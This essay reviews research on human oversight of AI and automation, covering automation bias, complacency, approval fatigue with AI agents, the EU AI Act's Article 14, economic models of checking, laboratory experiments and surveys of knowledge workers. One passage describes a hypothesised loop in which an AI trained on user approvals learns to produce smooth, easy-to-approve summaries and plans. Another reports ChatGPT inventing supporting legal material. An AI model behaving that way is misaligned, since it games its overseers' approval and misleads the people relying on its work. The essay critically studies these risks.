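The person using a chatbot is usually also the one overseeing it. This helps because she knows what she asked for and will be embarrassed if the answer is wrong. But she also wants to finish her report, and if she misunderstood the market when she wrote the request, she will probably still misunderstand it when she reads the answer. Mitchell and colleagues suggest separating the two roles where possible, but few offices can give every routine draft a second reader.

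The last difference is that much office work has no single right answer. The size of the heat pump market has one, within some margin, but there may be three defensible answers to which country a client should enter. When no decision is uniquely best, the checker can reasonably ask only whether the answer is good enough. She still needs knowledge to judge that, and it becomes hard to say when she has failed. Lee and colleagues point out that accepting a correct but poor answer isn't strictly overreliance. An analyst could therefore approve mediocre recommendations for years without making any mistake that would count in a study of missed errors.

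### What AI agents change

An AI agent is software that carries out a task in many steps, often by running programs or editing files, without a person directing each step. Using an agent resembles control-room work in some ways that using a chatbot does not. The agent acts while the user is supposed to be supervising, and some of its actions, such as deleting data, can be hard to reverse.

Generative AI tools also produce a lot of work to review. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic makes Claude and is reporting on itself, and it warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. Anthropic is also far from typical. Fortune (2026)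 reported lower figures elsewhere, including about 30 per cent of code at Microsoft in April 2025 and about 29 per cent of American Python functions in a study of the code-sharing site GitHub, though these figures are older and measure somewhat different things.

An engineer who reads every line as carefully as before needs eight times as long to read eight times the code. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up. Reviewers may also read less closely. Simkute and colleagues describe stock traders who moved from making trades to monitoring automated ones. The traders couldn't follow the trades in real time, so they watched at a more general level and missed more trades. According to Mitchell and colleagues, programmers who oversee agents take similar shortcuts. They treat the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume that code is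 correct if it passes its tests.

Users can also lose track of the work. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Bainbridge wrote about this loss of a current picture of the work, and it can happen to someone whose programming skills are intact.

Many agents ask for permission before they act. When they ask often, users may stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. Suppose an agent asks a programmer for permission 60 times a day, and one request in 500 would do real damage. She meets a dangerous request about once every eight working days, among hundreds of harmless ones. In most weeks, approving requests without reading them will seem safe. But a permission request interrupts the user and requires a decision, unlike the rare signals in the vigilance experiments.

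Mitchell and colleagues think careless approvals could make later systems worse. Developers train many AI models on human feedback, and they may count a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, even when the user was tired and approved a plan because it read smoothly. A system trained to get more approvals may then learn to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve, and users will examine those even less.

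Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential loop and don't show that it has happened. It could happen only if developers used approvals in training without independently checking whether the approved work was good. Mitchell and colleagues also note that developers are moving towards feedback from AI models. That could weaken the loop by giving human approvals less influence, but it would also remove a human check.

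Approvals and corrections are ambiguous evidence even if they have no effect on training. Anthropic reports that its staff have corrected Claude or taken over from it less and less often over the past year, and concludes that Claude's code works. Claude may well have improved, as other measures in the same article suggest, but corrections would also become rarer if staff were checking less. To tell these explanations apart, the company would need to know how many errors staff missed.

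### What Article 14 asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act explicitly addresses automation bias. Its Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them, as the European Commission's *Article 14* page explains. Software that screens job applicants counts as high-risk, but a system used to write an ordinary market report would not. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says the article also requires that overseers understand the system's capacities and limitations and remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on its output. It adds that it is still difficult to set clear standards for deciding when someone has recognised automation bias or when oversight is effective.

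Awareness of automation bias may not do much by itself. Endsley cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their own situation awareness corresponded very poorly to objective measures of it. In a survey she describes, 46 per cent of Tesla drivers believed that Autopilot had improved their awareness, while 45 per cent reported greater complacency. An overseer can know that automation bias exists and sincerely think it isn't affecting her at the moment. The AI Act requires providers to enable awareness of the bias, but *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that this focus doesn't adequately address design and context as causes. A provider can print a warning about overreliance, but that doesn't give an analyst another hour to check or teach a junior who has never reconciled two sales series to recognise double counting.

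### Skills that nobody misses

People have long worried about new tools. Lee and colleagues mention Socrates' objections to writing, the abbot Trithemius's to printing and arithmetic teachers' to calculators. Few people now regret that they can't do long division quickly, and a driver who has forgotten how to read a map still arrives if the satellite navigation works. *AI as Part of Self* notes that outside aids have often led people to reorganise and specialise their mental work without any general decline. On this view, unused skills do fade, but the loss mostly matters little.

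*AI as Part of Self* replies that generative AI also takes over evaluation, so people may lose the ability they would use to judge the tool. This is reasonable as long as somebody still has to judge it. Nobody needs to check a calculator's long division, because calculators get it right. The user needs only enough sense of size to notice that she typed an extra zero. Likewise, an analyst can safely forget how to format a chart if the tool does it reliably. But if the tool adds wholesalers' sales to manufacturers' sales, she still needs to know that wholesalers resell manufacturers' products, so that she can catch the double counting.

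More skills could become safe to forget, and checking might eventually be one of them. Anthropic estimates that an automated review by Claude of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Its engineers had missed all of these bugs, so catching a third would be a real improvement, but both the engineers and Claude would have missed the rest.

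Mitchell and colleagues address a milder version of the objection, that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas the user of an agent is asked to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This argument is stronger for agents than for a tool that drafts reports, since a draft is also a document to evaluate. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. As evidence that the problem is already here, they cite users' own accounts and a study of brain activity during essay writing. Neither shows how well people will check AI work after several years of using it.

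### A model in which firms need more knowledge

Economists have a different reason to doubt that generative AI will leave offices full of people who can't check it. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, model a firm whose junior workers solve the easier problems and ask experts about the rest. A worker's knowledge x runs from 0 to 1, and she can solve that share of problems alone. The firm pays her w + ½kx², so each extra bit of knowledge costs more than the last. An expert knows everything, and each question takes up t units of an expert's time. If the firm needs L units of worker time per problem, it pays

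cost = (w + ½kx²)L + (w + ½k)(1 − x)t.

The first part is the workers' pay and the second is the experts'. The cost is lowest when

x = (k + 2w)t / (2kL),

as long as this is no more than 1. Without AI, L is 1. Now suppose the firm has AI do the easiest share r of the problems, with an error rate h. Workers spend v units of time checking each AI answer and c units redoing each wrong one, so

L = (1 − r) + (v + hc)r.

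In one illustration, Xu and colleagues set k at 0.8, w at 0.25, t at 0.8, v at 0.5 and c at 0.8. Without AI, the best level of worker knowledge is 0.65. If AI does half the problems and gets 10 per cent of those wrong, L falls to 0.79 and the best level rises to about 0.82. The firm needs fewer hours of junior work, so it can afford to hire more knowledgeable juniors, who ask the experts fewer questions.

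Time spent checking increases L, which lowers the best level of knowledge, so checking does not cause this particular rise. But workers must also know enough to check the hardest problem the AI does, so x must be at least r. If AI does 90 per cent of the problems and gets 40 per cent of them wrong, the cost formula alone gives about 0.78, but the firm has to hire at 0.90. The prediction also depends on how the firm uses AI. Xu and colleagues find that the knowledge required of junior workers falls if AI extends what they can do themselves, or if the firm uses it to replace or assist the experts.

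Where the model does predict a rise, firms have a reason to pay for knowledgeable checkers. Bainbridge also thought that automation could demand more skill from the people who remained, but she worried about where they would get it. The model leaves out this problem. It assumes that a firm can see exactly how much each candidate knows and hire anyone it wants at the going wage. It also assumes that people's knowledge doesn't fade and that they don't have to acquire it by doing the work that AI now does.

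Xu and colleagues also assume that checking removes every error. They cite other work that drops some of these assumptions. Bastani and Cachon (2025) show that motivating people to stay vigilant can become more expensive as AI errors become rarer. In a 2026 model by Siderius and colleagues, reliance on AI can erode workers' expertise over time, and firms may spend too little on oversight and tolerate the loss.

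How well hiring solves the problem therefore depends on who is available. The analyst's firm could recruit someone who spent ten years reconciling sales figures by hand, and she would probably catch the €9 billion error. Whoever replaces her in twenty years would also need to have learned that skill elsewhere.

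## Laboratory experiments on people monitoring automation

Xu and colleagues assume that workers who check an AI tool's answers find every wrong one. Psychologists have tested a version of this assumption with people who supervised simple automatic systems. Mackworth had already shown that people miss more signals the longer they watch a dull display, but his watchers had nothing else to do, while most people who supervise a machine have other work to do at the same time.

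Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people each complete four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. The participants did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch.

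The researchers varied the routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at spotting its failures than the others. Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency and presented the result as the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance.

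When people only had to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability changed. So the malfunctions weren't hard to see, and people knew what to look for. They missed malfunctions when they also had to track and manage fuel, much like the analyst who read her draft only for tone. The experiment is good evidence that people check less, but not that they lose skill, because two hours is too short a time to forget how to read a gauge.

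An office worker who saves an hour by using an AI tool usually fills it with other work. The time saving that justifies buying the tool therefore also brings competing work, which made participants in the experiment miss failures. But the participants had to do all their tasks at once, whereas an office worker can, for example, answer email first and then check the AI's draft.

The comparison between constant and changing reliability is harder to apply to generative AI. An automated routine whose reliability rises and falls may remind people that it can fail, while a tool that gets one figure in 400 wrong, month after month, gives few such reminders. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a computer simulation, built from a network of simple connected units, that reproduces both the basic effect and the influence of changing reliability. According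 to the paper, researchers already understood well when complacency occurs but had no strong psychological theory of why. A simulation can show that a mechanism is enough to produce the effect, but people may produce it in another way.

### Experts, practice and training

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, traces both complacency and automation bias largely to attention and concludes that experts show them as well as novices. Simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals.

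If attention is the main cause, that would explain why expertise gives little protection. An analyst with twenty years' experience who would recognise double counting at once will still miss it in a table she doesn't read. This is a problem for the firm in Xu and colleagues' model, which pays for more knowledgeable juniors and expects them to find the tool's errors. The finding about teams suggests that a second reader may not help either, particularly if each reader expects the other to check the numbers.

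The review's findings are compatible with experts missing fewer errors than novices, even if both groups miss some. Its conclusion about training covers only the methods researchers had tried by then, and telling people to be careful is a different method from letting them experience a failure.

### How much checking is enough

The 1993 experiment compared two groups with each other, but not with a person who divided her attention as well as possible. The human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the idea of complacency on these grounds. They argued that it may be right to check a reliable system only rarely, so researchers must work out how often a person should have looked before they call her complacent. A missed failure doesn't prove complacency, because even someone who looks as often as she should will sometimes be looking elsewhere when the system fails.

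A simple version of that standard weighs the cost of a check against the loss it can be expected to prevent. A check is worth making when

p × L × c > k,

where p is the probability that the item is wrong, L is the loss if the error gets through, c is the chance that the check catches the error, and k is the cost of checking. This means that the analyst should check whenever p is higher than k / (L × c).

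Suppose, for illustration, that a wrong figure costs €200 to correct once a client has seen it, that an analyst catches 80 per cent of the wrong figures she checks, and that each check takes €5 worth of her time. Checking is then worthwhile if the error rate is above 5 / (200 × 0.8), or about 3 per cent. If the tool gets one figure in 400 (0.25 per cent) wrong, a check prevents an average loss of only 40 cents, so she is right to skip it. If the client is going to build a factory based on one figure, and an error in it would cost €20,000, the threshold for that figure falls to about 0.03 per cent and she should check it.

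To use this rule she needs to know p. If the tool's error rate were exactly at the 3 per cent threshold, she would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of finding no errors in 118 checks. She would therefore need about 118 clean checks, costing €590 of her time, to be fairly confident that checking wasn't worth it. A new version of the tool might then have a different error rate.

Under this rule, lost skill could also lead to less checking. Suppose the analyst's knowledge fades until she catches only 20 per cent of the wrong figures she looks at. The error rate above which checking is worthwhile then rises from about 3 per cent to 12.5 per cent. If the tool gets 5 per cent of such figures wrong, she no longer has good reason to check them, so by this standard she isn't complacent when she skims the draft. The firm would do better to restore her skill than to tell her to check more.

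The rule leaves out some benefits of checking, which can also show her how often the tool is wrong and give her practice with the data. The result also depends on whose losses she counts, because checking takes her own time, while most of the harm from a mistake falls on the client or the firm. She may therefore check less than would be best for them while still acting sensibly from her own point of view.

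### Whether complacency explains anything

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel objected more fundamentally that complacency is a folk label, an everyday word mistaken for an explanation. If an investigator says that an analyst missed an error because she was complacent, and his only evidence is that she missed it, he hasn't explained why she missed it. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied that such concepts have experimental support.

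The 1993 experiment avoids circular reasoning. The researchers set the conditions in advance and found that people missed more failures under some than under others, so another laboratory could refute the claim that "people miss more failures of a steady system when they are busy". But the researchers could have made that claim without the word "complacency". The charge of circularity is stronger against accident reports, where investigators usually apply the word after the accident.

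Researchers also define complacency differently. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied what people do the first time a decision aid fails in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. They linked wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. Other researchers count errors of omission as automation bias too, so if an analyst overlooks a figure because the tool didn't highlight it, one study would call the error complacency and another would call it automation bias.

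Alberdi and colleagues (2009) accept that people do worse with imperfect computer help but doubt that complacency is always the reason. They argue that such effects may often come from how people make difficult decisions under uncertainty, and that how people use a computer's help depends on the case, their skill and the system's design. Suppose the analyst reads the €9 billion figure carefully and vaguely remembers something lower, but can't say why. She knows that the tool is usually right and that her memory is often wrong, so she accepts the figure. A colleague who saw only the finished report would say she hadn't checked the figure. A reminder to pay attention wouldn't help her, because she was already paying attention but didn't know enough to trust her doubt.

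### Recovering after the automation fails

In an experiment published in 1995, Endsley and Kiris studied how people cope when automation fails. Participants did a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to recommend a decision. After the system failed, participants took longer to make decisions, which was associated with poorer awareness of the situation. How much awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive thinking, because people process information differently when they review a recommendation than when they make the decision themselves.

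Participants only had to navigate, so competing work can't explain this result, though it can explain the misses in the 1993 experiment. Even if an office protected its analysts from every interruption, they might still approve reports they didn't really understand.

Endsley and Kiris mention loss of skill as another possible reason people struggle to take over from automation, but a laboratory experiment is too short for much skill to fade. Their result fits better with Bainbridge's account of operators who take over without knowing the current state of the plant. The harm Endsley and Kiris found was a delay, which matters less in an office than in a cockpit.

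Their finding about control suggested a remedy, automating only part of a task so that people stay involved in the rest. Endsley and David Kaber followed up with *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which compared ways of dividing a dynamic control task between a person and a computer. If partial automation does keep people involved, the degree of automation should matter as well as whether a task is automated at all.

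### Higher degrees of automation

Some researchers predict more generally that the more a system does, the better people perform while it works and the worse they perform when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, give the example of a system that helps surgeons orient themselves during an operation. If the prediction holds, a more automated version will make surgeons faster and more accurate while it works, but its errors will do more damage.

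DOA stands for "degree of automation". A system can collect information, analyse it, choose an action or carry it out. Its DOA is higher if it does more of the later steps, or if it leaves less of any one step to the person. A tool that finds the heat pump sales data has a low DOA. One that also reconciles the two series has a higher DOA, and one that then recommends which country the client should enter has a higher DOA still.

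A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, co-written by three of the paper's four authors, had tested the prediction. Few of the original reports gave effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by how well people performed, counting statistically insignificant differences as ties. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The averages broadly fit the prediction.

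| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people reported it | 12 | −0.24 |

These averages measure how consistently the experiments point in one direction, not how much worse people performed. People who had worked with a higher degree of automation did worse after a breakdown in only five of the nine experiments that tested this. In Endsley and Kaber's follow-up, performance after a failure had almost no relation to the degree of automation, and awareness improved as automation increased.

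The harm appeared much greater when systems chose what to do instead of only analysing information. In experiments that compared the two kinds of system, the average effect on performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The researchers recommended keeping people involved in decisions wherever having to take over from the system is a serious concern. The analyst, for example, would let the tool reconcile the sales figures but choose the country herself. The advice may be sound, but the −0.90 comes from only two experiments, both run by the same three people, two of whom also worked on the meta-analysis.

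The result for breakdowns is about people taking over the work themselves, as an analyst would have to do on a day when her AI tool was down. It doesn't cover whether people notice wrong answers from a tool that is still running. The researchers counted failures to notice such errors as signs of poor situation awareness and combined them with direct tests of what people knew, so the average for awareness doesn't show missed errors separately either.

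The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) examined whether the lumberjack effect occurs among professionals. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant, either manually or with one of three degrees of computer support. Contrary to the prediction, the crews' situation awareness rose with the degree of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning found no effect on workload or on how the crews performed when something failed. They concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

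Wickens and colleagues replied that this wasn't a proper test. The support system guided crews through tests of the plant's pressure-relief system, and it kept working when the failure occurred, which was a valve that didn't close. A crew with more help from a working system might well handle a broken valve better, but that wouldn't show what happens when the system gives wrong instructions. They also objected to the measure of awareness, which asked operators how important various readings were at a given moment. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open.

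Wickens and colleagues had three further complaints about the evidence. The experiment didn't measure how well crews performed in routine conditions, so it couldn't test the benefit that the lumberjack effect predicts. With eight crews in each condition, it may also have been too small to detect a difference in performance after a failure. And the operators' own ratings showed more of the expected problems at higher degrees of automation, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because the performance measures didn't show the same pattern. Wickens and colleagues were defending their own model, but they conceded that there was little data from professionals in realistic settings and that the question remained open.

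Their point about the valve is especially relevant to office work. The crews were like an analyst who uses a reliable AI tool to find a mistake in a company's accounts. The more pressing worry is that the tool's own draft contains the mistake, and the crews never faced a problem like that. Their results therefore give little reassurance about generative AI, though they weaken the general claim that more automation makes people less aware of what is happening.

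In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning had argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so researchers can't use experiments on simple systems to deduce how people will perform in complex ones. They preferred to study complex settings directly and draw general lessons from them. If they are right, results from students watching gauges are a poor guide to how nuclear operators perform, and results from either group may not apply to market analysts.

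Results can be inconsistent even within one familiar activity. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some studies found a less suitable mental workload in drivers supervising a partly self-driving car than in drivers in full control, while others found about the same workload. Some studies also found that the supervising drivers looked away from the road much more often, but the findings on this were mixed too. Checking a draft is a different task from supervising a car, so experiments in which people check the output of generative AI are a more direct test of what an analyst would miss.

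## Surveys of knowledge workers on confidence and critical thinking

Many participants in the laboratory experiments spent an hour or two supervising a simulated machine. In a survey, researchers can ask people who use generative AI in their own jobs why they checked one answer and not another, but the researchers have to rely on what those people report.

In 2025, Lee and colleagues at Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University published a survey on how knowledge workers' confidence relates to their critical thinking. Workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and most workers surveyed said that AI made thinking take less effort. The survey can't establish that AI weakens people's thinking.

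### What the participants answered

Lee and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants had to use generative AI at work at least once a week. The researchers received 333 responses and dropped 14 that showed too little effort, leaving 319 people. They lived in many countries and had varied jobs, including programming, office administration and teaching. About 72 per cent were under 35, and nearly all used ChatGPT.

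Each participant described three real tasks, if possible one in which the AI created something, one in which it supplied information and one in which it gave advice. After removing vague and duplicate answers, the researchers had 936 examples. For each one, participants gave three kinds of answer:

- They said yes or no to whether they had done any critical thinking.
- They compared the effort of six mental activities with and without AI, on a five-step scale from "much less effort" to "much more effort".
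- They rated three kinds of confidence from 1 to 5: in their own ability to do the task without AI, in the AI's ability to do it, and in their own ability to evaluate the AI's output in the course of normal work.

Participants reported critical thinking in 555 examples, or about 59 per cent, but they did not necessarily look for errors in all of them. One nurse checked a pamphlet for diabetic patients against her hospital's guidelines, a check that can catch mistakes. But a teacher also described noticing that an AI picture for a lesson on hand washing had no soap dispensers, and 45 people described adjusting the style of the output. An analyst could rewrite every stiff sentence in her heat pump report, truthfully report critical thinking, and still send out the wrong market size.

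The wording of the question also makes the 59 per cent hard to interpret. Participants said whether they had "ever" thought critically when doing the task with AI, so a yes could mean every time or one time in fifty. Before participants answered, the researchers explained critical thinking with examples such as verifying code. This helped people recognise it in their own work, but it may also have made them reluctant to say they hadn't done any.

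### How confidence relates to critical thinking

Lee and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how each factor relates to the odds of a yes when the other factors stay the same. The odds are the probability of a yes divided by the probability of a no, so a worker with a 60 per cent chance of reporting critical thinking has odds of 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. If p is that probability, the main part of the model is

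ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + u − 0.69A + 0.26S + 0.31E + 0.52R + …

Here A is confidence in the AI, S is confidence in oneself, E is confidence in evaluating the output, and R is a person's general tendency to reflect on their work. The constant a is the same for everyone. The term u differs for each participant, because someone who thinks critically about one task is more likely to do so about the next. The remaining terms cover the type of task, general trust in AI, age, gender and occupation.

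The coefficients are on a logarithmic scale, so raising e (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient gives the multiplier for the odds. For confidence in the AI, the coefficient is −0.69 and the multiplier is about 0.50, so each extra point of confidence roughly halves the odds. The table shows what this means for a worker who starts at 60 per cent.

| Difference, other things equal | Odds multiplied by | New chance of reporting critical thinking |
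|---|---|---|
| One point more confidence in the AI | 0.50 | 43% |
| Two points more confidence in the AI | 0.25 | 27% |
| One point more confidence in oneself | 1.30 | 66% |
| One point more confidence in evaluating the output | 1.36 | 67% |
| One standard deviation more reflective | 1.68 | 72% |

The size of the drop in probability depends on where the worker starts. Someone at 90 per cent has odds of 9, and halving those odds lowers the probability only to about 82 per cent. The tendency to reflect is measured in standard deviations, whereas confidence is measured in points on a rating scale. A person one standard deviation above average is more reflective than roughly five in six people, which may be a bigger difference than one point of confidence. The larger coefficient for the tendency to reflect therefore doesn't show that it matters more than self-confidence.

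A worker who is one point more confident on all three measures has about a 57 per cent chance of reporting critical thinking, close to where she started, because the three confidence coefficients almost cancel out. People reported the least critical thinking when they were confident in the AI but not in themselves. One participant, for example, doubted their ability to write legal letters. Lee and colleagues say such self-doubt led people to accept the AI's output by default.

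The results for self-confidence are less certain than the result for confidence in the AI. Lee and colleagues tested 98 coefficients across this model and six others on effort. If none of the factors mattered, about five coefficients would still look significant by chance at the usual 5 per cent level, so they applied a correction. The corrected p-values were below 0.001 for confidence in the AI and for the tendency to reflect. They were 0.026 for confidence in oneself and 0.046 for confidence in evaluating the output, both fairly close to the 0.05 limit.

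General trust in AI had no significant link with critical thinking (coefficient −0.01). Lee and colleagues suggest that confidence in the AI for the particular task already captures the relevant trust. For example, an analyst may trust the tool to correct her grammar but not to calculate a market size. Age, gender, occupation and type of task had no significant link either, though only seven participants were 55 or older.

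The self-confidence result doesn't necessarily contradict the laboratory finding that experts become complacent too, because self-confidence isn't the same as expertise. Lee and colleagues warn that people may misjudge their own ability. Confident workers may also remember or describe more of their checking without doing more of it.

If the result did hold for real skill, it would suggest another way that skill loss could lead to missed errors. An analyst who knows her grasp of the market has faded might stop questioning the tool, while one who hasn't noticed might check as often as before but recognise fewer mistakes. The survey can't distinguish these two analysts because it didn't measure their skill.

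### Less effort and different work

Most participants said AI reduced the effort of all six activities. They could mark an activity as irrelevant to a task, so each row below covers 753 to 849 examples.

| Activity | Less effort | About the same | More effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (recalling facts) | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Comprehension (organising and summarising ideas) | 79% | 16% | 5% |
| Application (solving problems) | 69% | 26% | 5% |
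| Analysis (breaking a problem down) | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Synthesis (putting ideas together) | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| Evaluation (judging quality) | 55% | 29% | 16% |

Evaluation is the activity closest to checking, and AI helped with it least. Participants said it took more effort than before in 16 per cent of examples, about three times the share for any other activity, but less effort in more than half. The reduced effort would be worrying if they were judging AI drafts less carefully than they used to judge their own, but some described a benefit. One man used to send his text through several rounds of feedback from colleagues, and could now ask the AI for alternative versions and compare them himself.

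People who were more confident in the AI reported less effort for every activity except application, where the link wasn't statistically significant. The link was strongest for evaluation, where each extra point of confidence went with a rating 0.23 lower on the five-step effort scale. Someone extremely confident in the AI would be almost one full step below someone with no confidence in it, roughly the difference between "about the same" and "less effort". Self-confidence had a weaker link in the opposite direction. People who were sure they could do the task themselves reported slightly more effort in application and evaluation, perhaps because they did more to steer the AI.

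Participants also explained their ratings in their own words, and Lee and colleagues identified three shifts in where the effort went.

The first shift is from gathering information to verifying it. Of the participants, 111 said AI made it easier to find information, but 56 said they had to work to verify it because it could be wrong. A lawyer who used ChatGPT to look for relevant laws said it tended to make up material that supported whatever point he was making, and checking this took valuable time.

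People also moved from solving problems to integrating the AI's solutions into their work. Seventy-seven participants found problem-solving easier because the AI answered their particular question, while 19 found it an effort to adapt the answer. One programmer spent more effort fitting generated code into an existing program than it would have taken to write the code from scratch.

The third shift is from doing a task to what Lee and colleagues call stewardship, which means guiding the AI and judging its work while remaining responsible for the result. Automatic drafting saved effort for 129 participants, but 48 described having to steer the AI constantly. Lee and colleagues chose "stewardship" over "collaboration" because the AI cannot share the responsibility. The heat pump analyst, for example, no longer adds up the sales figures, but the client will blame her if the total is wrong.

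In all three shifts, more people described saving effort than taking on new effort. But people may be more likely to mention saved effort than added effort, so these counts don't show how much time anyone saved overall.

### Why workers let answers through

The free-text answers also describe what kept people from thinking critically or made it difficult.

| Barrier | Participants who described it, out of 319 |
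|---|---|
| Trust in the AI and reliance on it | 83 |
| Difficulty improving the AI's answer | 72 |
| Difficulty inspecting the answer, for example through lack of knowledge | 58 |
| The task seemed trivial | 55 |
| Lack of time | 44 |
| The AI's output was secondary to the goal | 14 |
| Checking wasn't part of the job | 11 |

Two researchers coded these answers. The counts don't show how common each barrier is among office workers, because a participant may have faced a barrier without mentioning it.

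Trust in AI, the most frequent barrier to critical thinking, was sensible in some cases and misplaced in others. One participant asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound more professional and didn't think critically because the task was simple and the tool could obviously do it. Another believed that ChatGPT always gave truthful information. A reminder that AI makes mistakes might help the second participant, but the first may not need one.

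Lack of time can also keep workers from thinking critically about AI output. A sales representative who could lose their job for missing a daily quota used AI to save time, and said this left little room to think about the results. Someone who wrote a company's marketing campaigns didn't verify ChatGPT's text because another part of the team would do so. That may work if the others do check, but laboratory research has found that teams are also prone to automation bias.

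The 58 people who had trouble inspecting AI answers are the most relevant to whether missing knowledge leads to missed errors. One explained that it is hard to tell whether the AI is right when the subject is unfamiliar, such as a translation or a mathematical problem. More time or attention would do little to help this person. Nothing in the response suggests that AI caused the gap in knowledge, but generative AI lets people produce work in subjects they don't know.

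Lee and colleagues also recorded why people did think critically. Of the participants, 116 wanted to avoid harm, such as faulty code or trouble with a regulator, 74 wanted to produce better work, and only 13 mentioned developing their skills. One of those 13 studied ChatGPT's corrections to an important email and said his later emails needed less correction. He believed using AI had improved his skills, but his evidence is informal, as is most evidence of skill loss.

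### Whether the results show that AI weakens thinking

Lee and colleagues say their analysis doesn't establish causation. They also didn't measure anyone's ability to think, and they surveyed each person only once. In their conclusion, they mention a possible loss of skill in independent problem-solving, but that concern comes from earlier work, including Bainbridge's, and they didn't test it.

They give four possible explanations for why people report less effort:

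1. People think as critically as before, but the AI supports them.
2. They hand the critical thinking over to the AI.
3. They do less critical thinking overall.
4. They confuse an easier task with easier critical thinking.

Workers who say that evaluation takes less effort with AI may not be doing less of their own checking. Suppose four analysts give this answer. Two of them do check less. One asks the tool whether its market size estimate is plausible and accepts its answer, and the other reads the draft once and sends it. The remaining two check as thoroughly as before. One finds this easier because the tool puts both sales series side by side. The other finds it just as hard, but ticks "less effort" because the report took one hour instead of six.

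Lee and colleagues observed that some participants confused easier work with less critical thinking, often when they were satisfied with the AI's answer. The questionnaire may have encouraged this confusion, because the effort question asked whether AI had made their work easier or harder before it asked about the six activities.

The link between confidence and critical thinking also has several explanations. Confidence in the AI may make people think less critically, as is commonly assumed, but critical thinking may also change their confidence. An analyst who finds double counting in a draft will probably rate the tool lower. In the questionnaire, the confidence ratings came after the questions about critical thinking, so participants may have been thinking of errors they had found when they rated their confidence. This explanation holds only if people found errors fairly often, because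 a check that finds nothing would tend to raise confidence.

Task difficulty could also produce the link between high confidence in AI and less critical thinking by itself. Suppose a worker uses AI for 100 simple tasks and 100 hard ones, and thinks critically about 30 per cent of the simple tasks and 80 per cent of the hard ones, whatever her confidence in the AI. If she is highly confident in the AI for 80 of the simple tasks and 20 of the hard ones, she thinks critically about 40 of the 100 tasks where her confidence is high and 70 of the 100 where it is low. Someone who compared only these totals might conclude that confidence had reduced her critical thinking. Lee and colleagues accounted for whether a task involved creation, information or advice, but not for how difficult it was or how serious an error would be. They suggest measuring difficulty in future work.

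Even if confidence leads people to think less, they may be right to do so. Someone who knows that an AI tool almost never makes mistakes on a task should check it less, according to the checking threshold described for the laboratory experiments. The survey did not record whether the AI's answers were correct, so it can't show how much of the reduction in critical thinking was complacency.

Lee and colleagues, following Bainbridge, argue that people who save their critical thinking for important tasks will get too little practice. That is a reason to check some low-stakes work even when it would be safe not to, but the survey can't show how much practice people need.

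The sample limits the findings as well. Every participant used AI at least weekly, so the survey missed people who had given up on it because they didn't trust it. The survey was in English, and participants were mostly young and comfortable with technology. Lee and colleagues recommend think-aloud studies, studies with set tasks, and studies that follow users over time. A think-aloud study could distinguish between the four analysts, since the researchers would hear what each was checking.

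### Gerlich's survey of AI use and critical thinking

*AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025) reports that people who used AI more tended to have weaker critical thinking skills, and that cognitive offloading explains much of the link. The study surveyed 666 people in the United Kingdom and interviewed 50 of them. It covered AI tools in general, including virtual assistants and recommendation systems as well as generative AI. Gerlich recruited participants through social media, and nearly half of them had a doctorate, so they were not typical of British workers.

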